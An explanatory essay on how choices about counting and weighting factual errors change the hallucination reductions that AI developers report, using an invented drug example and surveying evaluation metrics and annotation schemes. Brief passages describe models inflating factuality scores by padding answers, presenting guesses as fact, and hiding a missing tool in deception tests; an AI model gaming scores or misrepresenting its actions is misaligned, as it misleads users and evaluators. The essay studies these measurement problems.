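# How the Definition of Factual Error Severity Changes Reported Honesty Gains

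## What a reported drop in factual errors counts

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make false statements in their answers. AI developers measure how often this happens, and when they release a new model they often report the change as a percentage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), the post announcing a new default model for ChatGPT, reported that the model produced "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" than its predecessor on questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Such a figure depends on both how the two models behave and what the developer chose to count, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell how much is due to each.

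An invented example shows the problem. Someone asks a chatbot what tarvolin is and how to take it. Tarvolin is a fictional tablet for high blood pressure, and the chatbot answers:

> Tarvolin lowers blood pressure. It relaxes the walls of the blood vessels. Regulators approved it in 1996. The usual adult dose is 50 mg once a day. It can cause dizziness. Grapefruit juice makes its effect stronger.

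Two of the six claims in the chatbot's answer are false. It gives the wrong year for tarvolin's approval, which was 1998, and a dose ten times the usual 5 mg. A reader who takes that dose may end up in hospital, while believing the wrong year does no harm.

The score for this answer depends on what is counted. Counting by claims, the answer is 33% wrong. Counting by answers, it is recorded as containing an error, but not how many. Counting by severity, it has one major error, and the mistake about the year is not counted. Now suppose the developer trains a new version that fixes only one of the two mistakes.

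| | Original answer | Year corrected | Dose corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are false | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Contains any error | yes | yes | yes |
| Contains a major error | yes | yes | no |

Correcting either the year or the dose halves the share of false claims. Neither correction alone changes the number of answers with any error, because the other error remains. The count of major errors does distinguish the important correction from the minor one, because it falls only when the dose is corrected.

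### The terms

A factual claim is one statement in an answer that a checker can find to be true or false, such as "Regulators approved it in 1996." Advice such as "Talk to your doctor" is not a factual claim because there is nothing to check.

Many developers and journalists call a false claim a hallucination, but they use the word loosely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) first describes hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", and later as "plausible but false statements". A mistake that the model hedges ("I think it was 1996") fits the second description but arguably not the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* widened the word to "false or misleading statements", which includes true sentences that leave a wrong impression. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September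 2026, describes a "capability-hallucination" test for misleading claims the model makes about its own abilities.

The phrase "hallucination rate" also has no fixed meaning. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document describing the model's testing and safety, uses it for the share of factual claims that contain an error. A few paragraphs later, for a test made of short questions, it uses the phrase for the share of questions the model gets wrong. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis uses it for yet another measure. Its *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Sol a hallucination rate of 54%. OpenAI reported 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, which scores just one point higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. Most of that gap probably comes from differences between the tests, not the models.

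The claim-level error rate is the share of false claims among all claims pooled from many answers, so one answer with forty claims counts as much as ten answers with four claims each. The response-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error of the kind the developer counts.

The kind of error counted makes a difference because errors vary in severity, meaning how much they matter. People usually judge severity by the likely consequence for someone who relies on the error. A severity threshold is the minimum severity at which an error counts. Both tarvolin errors count at the lowest threshold, but only the dose error counts at a higher one.

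Developers then compare an old model with a new one. The absolute reduction is the old rate minus the new rate, in percentage points. The relative reduction is that difference as a percentage of the old rate:

relative reduction = (old rate − new rate) ÷ old rate

A fall from 20% to 10% is a relative reduction of 50%, and so is a fall from 2% to 1%, although the first spares ten times as many people an error. Absolute and relative reductions can even move in opposite directions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra launch page. On the afternoon of September 3, when the page went up, it showed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor. By that evening the rates had changed to 2% and 9.4%, and a day later the original numbers were back. The evening edit lowered the absolute reduction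 from 8 points to 7.4 but raised the relative reduction, which headline writers prefer, from 66% to 79%. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance.

The prompt set is the set of questions a developer uses to compare the models. A grader model is a language model that finds, checks or rates errors in another model's answers, which would take human fact-checkers a very long time at this scale.

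### Five choices behind the percentage

A reported drop in factual errors depends on five decisions: which questions to ask, which claims to extract from the answers, what to treat as false, how serious an error must be to count, and which count to divide by which. Developers do not always publish all five.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three prompt sets: conversations heavy in facts, conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions, which it labels "high stakes". OpenAI warns that it picked hard cases and that the rates do not show how often the model errs in ordinary use. The "high stakes" label describes the questions, not the errors. The grader model checks for factual errors of any kind, so on a high-stakes question about tarvolin, the wrong year would count as much as the wrong dose.

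OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again reports tests on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged mistakes. If the old model in the comparison is one of those earlier models, the test is biased against it, because the set includes questions it got wrong but leaves out those that it got right and the new model got wrong. Readers also need to know how large a prompt set is, because percentages from a small set are noisy. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained to Forlini that the Astra card does not even give the number of test items for the internal hallucination benchmark.

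Next, a person or a model has to split each answer into claims. For one set of tests in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI had a model list all the factual claims "relevant to the prompt". The person in the example asked what tarvolin is and how to take it. If the grader model excludes the incorrect year of approval as irrelevant to that question, one of the five remaining claims is wrong, or 20%. If it keeps the year but splits the dose into an amount and a frequency, two of seven claims are wrong, or 29%. Either reading is defensible. No way of splitting the answer will catch an omission, though. If tarvolin were dangerous in pregnancy and the chatbot didn't mention it, none of these counts would include that as an error.

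Some claims are hard to classify as true or false, so the grader model in the same tests could also mark a claim "unsure". Suppose it does so for the claim about grapefruit juice. The tarvolin answer is then 33% wrong if the developer treats "unsure" as acceptable, 40% wrong if the developer drops the claim from the total, and 50% wrong if every unsupported claim counts as an error. In its tests on real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI also had humans check claims that the grader model had extracted. The humans and the model agreed on whether a claim was factual 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the model tended to catch more genuine errors than the humans did. This is reassuring about the grader model, but the level of disagreement suggests that "false" does not have one obvious meaning.

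The severity threshold can change within a single document. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI counted both minor and major errors when it reported the share of false claims, but only major errors when it reported the share of faulty answers. A year later, in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI counted an answer as faulty if it contained any error. Both cards report a response-level error rate, but the two rates are not comparable, and the term does not specify which errors count.

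A developer can also choose whether to divide false claims by all claims or faulty answers by all answers, and the choice matters even when nothing else changes. If the chatbot adds six more true statements about tarvolin, its claim-level error rate drops from 33% to 17%, although both errors remain. The unit and the threshold together explain how OpenAI could report two gains for the same pair of models in the GPT-5 card, 65% by claims and 78% by answers with a major error.

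Details tend to get lost when a figure is repeated. Van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, correctly reported OpenAI's finding that answers with at least one factual error had become about 68% less common, but the summary at the top of the same article gave this as "about 68% fewer factual errors". These claims differ because one answer can contain several errors. Suppose 50 of an old model's answers each contain one error, and only 16 of the new model's answers contain any, a drop of 68%. If each of those 16 contains three errors, the total has only fallen from 50 to 48. Rakt (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol vient de sortir*, left out even more detail, putting "half as many errors" (in French) in the headline with no unit, threshold or prompt set.

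### Being wrong and being dishonest

Developers and journalists often present a lower error rate as a gain in honesty, or in something close to it such as trustworthiness, although nothing described so far concerns honesty. OpenAI introduced the 52.5% figure by saying that its model was "now more dependable". In the results tables for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put the hallucination benchmark under "Alignment", the field's term for whether a model acts as people intend, alongside tests for breaking rules and exceeding authority. Later that month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* placed "Factuality" between professional work and coding, and gave alignment its own section. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, covers both subjects on one page. The press can link errors to dishonesty more bluntly. Al-Sibai's *GPT-5 Is Making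 Huge Factual Errors, Users Say* was about ordinary mistakes, but it ran under the label "Lie With A Smile".

Part of the explanation is that a grader model can check a claim against the web, whereas nobody can look up what a model believes. The reason a dose was wrong also makes no difference to the person who takes the tablet. A better reason comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing reward models for guessing when they are uncertain, so they produce plausible falsehoods instead of admitting that they do not know. If that is right, some factual errors are failures of honesty, because the model presents a guess as knowledge. A model that stopped doing this would make fewer factual errors and be more honest. But an error rate alone does not show how many of the errors are of this kind.

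Error and dishonesty are different faults. An answer is wrong when it doesn't match the facts, and dishonest when the speaker doesn't believe it, is less confident than the words convey, or uses it to create a false impression. Suppose the chatbot took its dose from a misprinted leaflet that it had good reason to trust. Then "50 mg" is a grave error but not a dishonest answer. Now suppose it had no information about the year of approval, picked 1998 and stated it flatly. The year happens to be correct, so it would not be counted as an error, but the chatbot has presented a guess as a fact. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs in the full sense, but developers can test for related behaviour without settling that. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI measured deception separately from hallucination and defined deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning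 or the actions it took. One such test, in the GPT-6 Astra card, gives the model a task that calls for a web search when the search tool is unavailable. A model that answers without mentioning the missing tool fails the test, even if every fact in its answer is correct.

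## Splitting an answer into claims and weighting them

Most error rates for long answers come from a procedure called decompose-then-verify. A grader model breaks an answer into claims, checks each one against evidence, and reports the share that passed or failed. Most versions count every claim equally, however trivial. Several research groups have tried to fix this by giving more weight to the claims that matter most to the question.

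### From an answer to a percentage

The grader model starts by listing the claims in an answer, and one sentence often contains several. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A single verdict on the whole sentence would hide that mixture, so *FActScore* evaluates each "atomic fact", a short statement containing one piece of information.

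Each claim then has to make sense alone. A checker that receives only "It relaxes the walls of the blood vessels" cannot tell what "it" is, so the grader model rewrites the claim as "Tarvolin relaxes the walls of the blood vessels." Language models do this well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a check by two of its authors, who compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 answers they came from. Only one claim misstated its answer, and 13 needed more context to make sense.

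Next the grader model looks for evidence, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or through a web search, and marks the claim. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), people judged 320 claims against search results. They found support for 55% of the claims, found a contradiction for only nine claims, and found the results inconclusive for the rest. The paper then merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, "unsupported", so most claims in that category are unproven rather than shown to be false.

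The checker can also be wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 flagged errors in answers about heart disease. Of these, 284 were real errors by the model, 235 were mistakes by the checker, and 87 came from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline.

The last step is to average over either claims or answers. Suppose one answer has two claims, one of them false, and another has 18 claims, all true. The claim-level error rate pools all the claims and is 1 in 20, or 5%. Averaging the two answers' error rates, 50% and 0%, gives 25%.

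### The formulas

Min and colleagues average over answers:

factual precision of an answer = supported claims ÷ all claims

FActScore = average factual precision over all the questions the model does not decline

*FActScore* assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every claim is equally important. The paper tests the measure on biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source, because biographies come reasonably close to meeting those conditions. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, also treats every claim as equally important.

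A model can raise its FActScore by saying little or by declining hard questions. Min and colleagues cite a short biography of Mary I of England that scores well on precision but never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. They advise publishing any FActScore with the share of questions the model declined and the average number of claims per answer.

In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which checks claims through Google Search, and with it LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. Their score adds a recall term, which gives credit for saying enough. If an answer has N claims, of which S have support, and K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall, then:

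precision P = S ÷ N

recall R = S ÷ K, but never more than 1

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

F1@K is low if either precision or recall is low. It also depends heavily on K, which the evaluator chooses. *HalluLens* (2025) gives GPT-4 Turbo's LongFact score as 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 with K at 64 because its answers contained fewer claims.

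VeriScore, the metric of Song and colleagues, keeps this formula but changes its inputs. The grader model extracts only verifiable claims, each of which describes a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, that a checker needs to identify it. It skips advice, opinions and fiction. When annotators compared claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE, they preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the tested models make in a given domain, so a model's score can fall when a model that makes more claims is added to the comparison.

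*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the grader, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor. OpenAI published the exact grader instructions for its GPT-5 tests on prompts from LongFact and FActScore. The grader model must make each claim self-contained and list repeated claims only once. Another copy of the grader then checks the claims in batches of ten, with up to three web searches per claim. The instructions limit the list to relevant claims, but they define relevance broadly enough to include any claim whose subject appears in the prompt or is related to one that does. The year of tarvolin's approval would therefore probably stay on the list. The procedure has no weights or recall term.

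### How the rate can fall while the error stays

With the year corrected, only the dose in the tarvolin answer is wrong, and the error rate is 17%. We now keep the wrong dose and change everything else in the answer.

A grader model could split the answer more finely. "It relaxes the walls of the blood vessels" becomes two claims, that tarvolin acts on the blood vessels and that it relaxes their walls. The statements about the year of approval, dizziness and grapefruit juice also become two claims each. The sentence about the dose becomes three claims, of which only the second is false: tarvolin has a usual adult dose, that dose is 50 mg, and adults take it once a day.

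The chatbot could also add a closing summary that repeats three true claims, or add four trivial claims such as "Tarvolin is a medicine" and "High blood pressure is a medical condition."

| Version of the answer | Claims | False claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year corrected | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Split more finely | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Three true claims repeated | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Four trivial claims added | 10 | 1 | 10% |
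| All of these changes | 21 | 1 | 5% |

In the last row, the three repeated claims also split into five. A fall from 17% to 5% is a relative reduction of 71%, even though the reader still takes ten times the right dose.

The recall term makes this worse. With K at 12, the original answer has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.42, so its F1 is 0.56. The padded answer has a precision of 0.95 and full recall, so its F1 is 0.98.

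Splitting an answer more finely lowers the error rate when a false statement contains many true parts, and raises it when several claims depend on the same mistake. If tarvolin acted on the kidneys, for example, "acts on the blood vessels" and "relaxes their walls" would both be false, and one mistake would count twice. Using the same grader for two models doesn't remove this effect, because models write differently. Min and colleagues found that Vicuna, an early open model, produced 51 facts per biography, while Alpaca, a competing model, produced 17.

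In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raised a small model's FActScore by training it to pad biographies. The ordinary model scored 54%, a version trained to write obvious statements scored 83%, and a version trained to repeat itself scored 78%. Even GPT-2, a 2019 model that knows very little, reached 82% after training on obvious statements. In a separate experiment, they took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added padding. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies outscored the originals.

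Their remedy, Core, is a filter between the splitting and the checking. It weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only a list of statements that are true of nearly anything in the domain, such as "this person exists". It then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim follows from another. With Core, the ordinary model scored 50%, the version with obvious statements 36% and the repetitive one 22%. GPT-2 fell below 1%.

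A filter like this should reduce the 21 tarvolin claims to seven by removing the trivial ones, the repetitions, and claims such as "tarvolin has side effects" that follow from a more specific claim. One of the seven would be false, for an error rate of 14%. Core therefore removes most of the padding. But it still counts a wrong dose the same as a wrong year of approval, because the year is specific enough to pass the filter and all the claims that pass have equal weight.

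Nobody has found the right size for a claim. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) confirms that how finely an answer is split affects the results, and that the best setting varies with the checker. If claims are too big, the checker can miss an error. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes cases where the checker passed a whole claim because strong evidence for two parts outweighed the evidence against the third. Claims that are too small lose their context. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither extreme is ideal.

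*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), a newer approach, keeps a claim's context but scores each part separately. VeriScore would treat the paper's example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments," as one claim, so a wrong year would make all of it false. TriQua separates the core statement about the population from its two conditions, counts each as one unit, and removes duplicates. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores were closer than VeriScore's to human scores, with an average error roughly 4 to 10% smaller. But the human scores also count every fact equally, so this test cannot show whether TriQua reflects how serious an error is.

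Partial credit may hide serious errors. In the cardiology audit, 42% of the real errors were wrong numerical thresholds, and another 24% got the strength or logic of a recommendation wrong. In errors like these, nearly everything in the sentence is right except the detail a doctor would act on. An answer that gives the right drug, patients and frequency but the wrong dose would earn most of its marks.

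### Weighting claims by importance

An importance weight measures how central a claim is to the question. Since 2003, evaluators of search systems have made this distinction by labelling facts as "vital" or merely "okay" for answering a query. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) brought these labels into claim checking with a set of metrics called VITAL.

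They first built a dataset, VitalErrors, to test whether existing metrics detect when an answer's most important fact is missing or false. They collected 6,733 questions, of which 3,000 had a single answer ("How many planets are in the solar system?") and the rest were open-ended ("Tell me about George Washington"). GPT-4o answered each one in a paragraph. It then made two altered copies of each answer, one with the most important fact removed and one with it falsified, changing as little else as possible. In an answer about Geronimo, for instance, it replaced "Apache" with "Sioux" in the opening sentence and left the rest unchanged.

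For VITAL, GPT-4o also labels each claim as vital, okay or less important, without regard to whether it is true. One metric is the share of vital claims that have support. Another flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support. Two more compare the answer with a list of vital facts drawn from source documents, to catch omissions. These are the results for the single-answer questions:

| | Unaltered answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
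|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital claims with support | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with any unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Vital facts covered | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers lacking any vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

FActScore fell by six points when the central fact was wrong and did not fall when it was missing, which is about what equal weighting implies. The answers averaged about 22 claims, so one false claim should lower the score by around 4.5 points. They averaged fewer than five vital claims, so the same error should lower the share of supported vital claims by around 22 points; the actual drop was 24.

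The gain was much smaller on open-ended questions because GPT-4o labelled about 11 of every 29 claims as vital. When the key fact was wrong, FActScore fell from 83.6% to 78.8%, and the share of vital claims that were supported fell from 82.7% to 75.4%. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace or their achievements.

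The flag for unsupported vital claims catches nearly 90% of the falsified single-answer responses, but it also marks 45% of the untouched ones. Some of those may contain real mistakes and others may be false alarms, and the experiment does not separate the two. GPT-4o wrote the answers, chose which fact to damage, labelled the vital claims and checked them. The results therefore show that GPT-4o is consistent about which facts it treats as important, but not that a reader would agree.

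VITAL's precision metrics in effect give vital claims a weight of one and all other claims a weight of zero. Wanner and colleagues also tried weights that decline steadily down the ranking, but they thought this assumed too much, and they left open how the weights should be set.

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, get their numbers from other language models. Their example is a question about China's largest ethnic minority. One answer correctly names the Zhuang but gets their population slightly wrong, while another names the Han, who are the majority. Each has one false claim out of four, so an equal-weight metric would rate them the same. Their weighted version is:

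weighted precision = total weight of the true claims ÷ total weight of all claims

To set the weights, three "expert" models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus) answer the same question. A claim gets a weight of 4 if all three make it, 3 if two do, and 2 if only one does. This works for true claims, but an error rate measures false claims, which good expert models will seldom make. For example, no expert would say that the usual dose of tarvolin is 50 mg, and Ning and colleagues don't specify what weight such a claim should get.

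The weight given to a false claim can greatly change the error rate. Suppose all three experts say that tarvolin lowers blood pressure and can cause dizziness, two mention grapefruit juice, one mentions the blood vessels, and one mentions the year of approval. The true claims in the chatbot's answer then have a total weight of 15. If the wrong dose gets a weight of 4 because all the experts gave a dose, the weighted error rate is 4 of 19, or 21%. If it gets a weight of 1 because no expert made that claim, the rate is 1 of 16, or 6%, well below the unweighted 17%. If it gets no weight, the rate is 0%.

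Ning and colleagues compared their combined score, a weighted version of F1, with two people's ratings of answers to 50 questions. The correlation was 0.70 (p = 0.036). These figures fit a comparison of nine points, one for each model tested, so the result concerns the ranking of models and is little evidence of how well the score rates single answers. Ning and colleagues did not report the correlation for an unweighted score, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed.

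Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, weight the facts an answer should have contained. Their method retrieves documents for a question and extracts a list of reference facts from them. A grader model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and again from 1 to 5 for salience (how central it is to the topic). After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the method combines them:

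importance = α × relevance + β × salience

weighted recall = total importance of the facts covered ÷ total importance of all reference facts

In the main version, α and β are both 1. Jafari and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two sizes of Llama 3.1, on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact prompts and 200 prompts from LongForm, a collection based on web documents. The models covered the few most important facts better than the full list. Jafari and colleagues also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. Their unweighted results support this for the biographies and for LongForm, where recall was between 4% and 9% and precision between 20% and 33%. But on LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

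Precision on the biographies was between 6% and 14%, compared with 58% for ChatGPT in 2023 on the same kind of task. Newer models are unlikely to have become so much worse. The retrieved documents neither supported nor contradicted most of the claims that failed, so the low absolute scores probably reflect limited evidence more than false statements.

Another limit of this method for counting errors is that its weights apply only to recall. If the chatbot says 50 mg, the method marks the true fact "the usual dose is 5 mg" as not covered, just as it would if the chatbot had never mentioned a dose. The false claim affects only the precision score, where it has the same weight as any other claim.

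### Importance is not harm

All of these weights measure how much a claim matters to the question, not what would happen to someone who relied on it. In their instructions to the grader model, Jafari and colleagues define the highest salience rating in terms of harm to the answer rather than to the reader: "essential; leaving it out would seriously harm the answer".

The two often go together, as they do for someone who asks how to take tarvolin and gets the wrong dose. But they can come apart in both directions:

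| Question | False claim in the answer | Importance | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I take tarvolin? | The usual dose is 50 mg. | high | high |
| When did regulators approve tarvolin? | They approved it in 1996. | high | none |
| What kind of drug is tarvolin? | In passing: grapefruit juice has no effect on it. | low | high |

VITAL would label the year in the second row as vital, since it is the whole answer. It would probably label the remark about grapefruit juice in the third row as less important, and its precision metrics would then exclude the remark. Weighting by importance can therefore be worse at catching dangerous errors than equal weighting, which at least counts the remark.

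VitalErrors does not show how often this happens. Its single-answer questions come from collections of trivia, search queries and encyclopedia puzzles, where an error such as calling Geronimo a Sioux invalidates the answer without endangering anyone. The dataset shows that VITAL is sensitive to errors that invalidate an answer, but it was not built to test for errors that hurt people.

One good reason to prefer importance anyway is that a grader model can judge it from the question and the answer alone, whereas judging harm requires a guess about the reader. A pharmacist who sees "50 mg" will notice the mistake, but a new patient may swallow the tablets. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) similarly argues that schemes for classifying hallucinations describe the text, while harm depends on the relationship between the text and its reader. Such schemes may give the same label to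 a hedged falsehood that the reader discounts and a confident one that the reader acts on. A developer who tests a model on thousands of stored prompts usually knows nothing about who wrote them, and two graders may well make different guesses about the reader.

This is a fairly strong argument about convenience, but it does not make importance a substitute for harm. Judging importance also takes guesswork when a question is open-ended. "Tell me about tarvolin" could come from a patient, a chemistry student or an investor, and each would consider different claims vital. Harm is sometimes easy to judge without knowing the reader, as with tarvolin's wrong dose and wrong year. Only the cases in between are hard to guess, and human raters who label errors as minor or major have to guess in those cases too.

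## Labelling an error as minor or major

Suppose the chatbot also told the patient that tarvolin starts working within a day, when it takes two weeks. One annotator labels this error minor, because waiting harms nobody. Another labels it major, because a patient who notices no change on the second day may take extra tablets. Both labels are reasonable, and which one is recorded depends on how the evaluators define "major", who applies the definition, what that person can see besides the error, and what happens when two people disagree.

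### Machine translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have rated errors this way for more than a decade. Their main framework, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), grew out of two EU projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. An annotator compares a translation with its source text, highlights each error, and gives it a category (such as mistranslation or punctuation) and a severity.

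Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, applied MQM to translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. Three professional translators rated each segment, roughly a sentence, and could see the whole document. They could label a problem major (a real error of translation or grammar), minor (a smaller imperfection) or neutral (a matter of taste). Many versions of MQM also have a critical level above major. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because its definition often depends on context, and they expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective. Dropping it matters little for news articles, but in a medicine leaflet it would give a fatal dose the same label as a confusing sentence about storage.

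To turn the labels into a score, Freitag and colleagues gave minor errors a weight of 1 and major errors a weight of 5. Minor punctuation errors, which don't change the meaning, got only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to mark up got 25. Neutral remarks had no weight. The MQM standard recommends 10 for a major error, but they tried values from 1 to 10 and found that 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart. This is a sensible way to choose a weight for a competition, but it doesn't show that a major error does five times as much damage as a minor one.

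The definitions left annotators a lot of room for judgment. They labelled only 5% of grammar errors as major in translations from English to German, and 18% in translations from Chinese to English, although the summary above seems to count such errors as major. Their labelling may have been closer to the instructions in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which list grammar that "could be better" as minor and reserve major for errors that seriously change the meaning or make the text hard to read or use.

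Across all categories, 12% of the errors in the German translations were major, compared with 47% in the English ones. Worse errors are expected in Chinese to English because it is the harder task. But different translators rated the two directions, and some of the gap could come from stricter labelling. The harshest of the six translators who rated Chinese to English gave an average error score 79% higher than the most lenient. They rated partly different documents, so strictness doesn't explain all of that difference.

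The raters' expertise also affected the result. Freitag and colleagues had professionals and crowd workers rate the Chinese to English translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. Of the ten versions, the professionals ranked a professional human translation second, while the crowd workers ranked it seventh. Crowd workers tended to prefer literal translations that were easy to rate.

The ranking by major errors alone was almost the same as the ranking by the full score. The ranking by minor errors alone was very different for Chinese to English, with that same human translation in last place. The ten versions all scored between 0.74 and 0.82 for minor errors, so small differences decided the order. A developer who counts every error equally gives these small differences far more influence than the MQM weights do.

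### Finding an error and rating it

Annotators who use MQM do not agree very well. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) recalculated agreement for the 2020 and 2021 WMT English-to-German data. Agreement was 0.21 and 0.23 for whole segments, and 0.46 and 0.50 for the marked stretches of text, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Annotators disagree more about what counts as an error than about how severe it is. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators news translations with errors already marked. The translators could delete a marked error, change its boundaries, category or severity, or add errors of their own. The first annotator was the same person, a different person, or an automatic grader, and the translators didn't know which. The table shows their actions as a percentage of the errors already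 marked, with Chinese to English first and English to German second.

| Who marked the errors first | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same person | 11%, 10% | 8%, 6% | 81%, 83% | 30%, 41% |
| Another person | 25%, 21% | 13%, 12% | 62%, 67% | 59%, 55% |
| An automatic grader | 29%, 25% | 23%, 28% | 48%, 48% | 174%, 202% |

When reviewing another person's work, translators changed about one marked error in eight. That figure includes changes to boundaries and categories, so they changed the severity less often than that. They added more than one new error for every two already marked. Even when reviewing their own work, they found many errors they had missed the first time.

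The table probably understates how much people differ on severity, because a reviewer who sees "major" next to an error may leave it unchanged. Riley and colleagues tested for this by planting false errors, all labelled major, on random words that no annotator had marked. Reviewers left 13% unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other, and one reviewer kept 79%. Annotators working independently would presumably disagree more about severity, though the gap seems unlikely to close entirely.

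A similar pattern appears in a task that classified errors by type rather than severity. In *ArabiGEE* (2026), two annotators classified errors in Arabic grammar and spelling, and they disagreed more often about whether a kind of error was present than about which type it was.

Evaluators can raise agreement by changing what annotators see. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), annotators who rated translations one at a time were inconsistent from one translation to the next, because nothing prompted them to treat similar errors alike. Showing two translations side by side addresses this. It would make sense to show answers from an old and a new chatbot the same way, since an annotator who sees both get tarvolin's onset wrong should give both errors the same label. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) found that annotators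 also agree more when they start from errors suggested by an AI system. But the planted errors are a reason to be somewhat suspicious of that agreement, since two annotators can agree because they both accepted the same bad suggestion.

### Benign, questionable and unwanted

No scheme for AI answers is as established as MQM, so evaluators tend to write their own levels. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 annotators, most of them experts in detecting hallucinations, labelled 660 summaries that ten language models wrote of 66 short passages. A hallucination here is anything in a summary that the passage doesn't support, even if it is true. If a passage says that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless contains a hallucination.

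The annotators chose among three labels. An unwanted hallucination contradicts the passage, or adds something that neither the passage nor general knowledge supports. A benign one goes beyond the passage, but is true or reasonable enough that a reader would accept it. The questionable label covers cases where people may disagree about whether there is a hallucination at all. Bao and colleagues rank benign as the least severe, then questionable, then unwanted, and give each summary the most severe label of anything in it.

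"Questionable" expresses doubt about the label, and "benign" mostly means that the added statement is true, so these categories don't measure severity, although they look like a severity scale. If a summary of the tarvolin leaflet gave the wrong year and the wrong dose, both errors would count equally as unwanted hallucinations.

Agreement fell as the choices became finer. On a scale like the ones above, it was 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations. It fell to 0.68 when benign cases were grouped with the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third option. These figures appear to describe the labels after annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. Bao and colleagues encouraged annotators to keep their labels if they felt confident, but people who discuss their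 labels still agree more than strangers with the same instructions would.

The choice of threshold changed which model looked best. These are the shares of summaries with a hallucination for three of the ten models, with each model's rank in brackets:

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1) | 52% (1) | 66% (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2) | 54% (2) | 62% (1) |
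| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4) | 62% (5) | 84% (7) |

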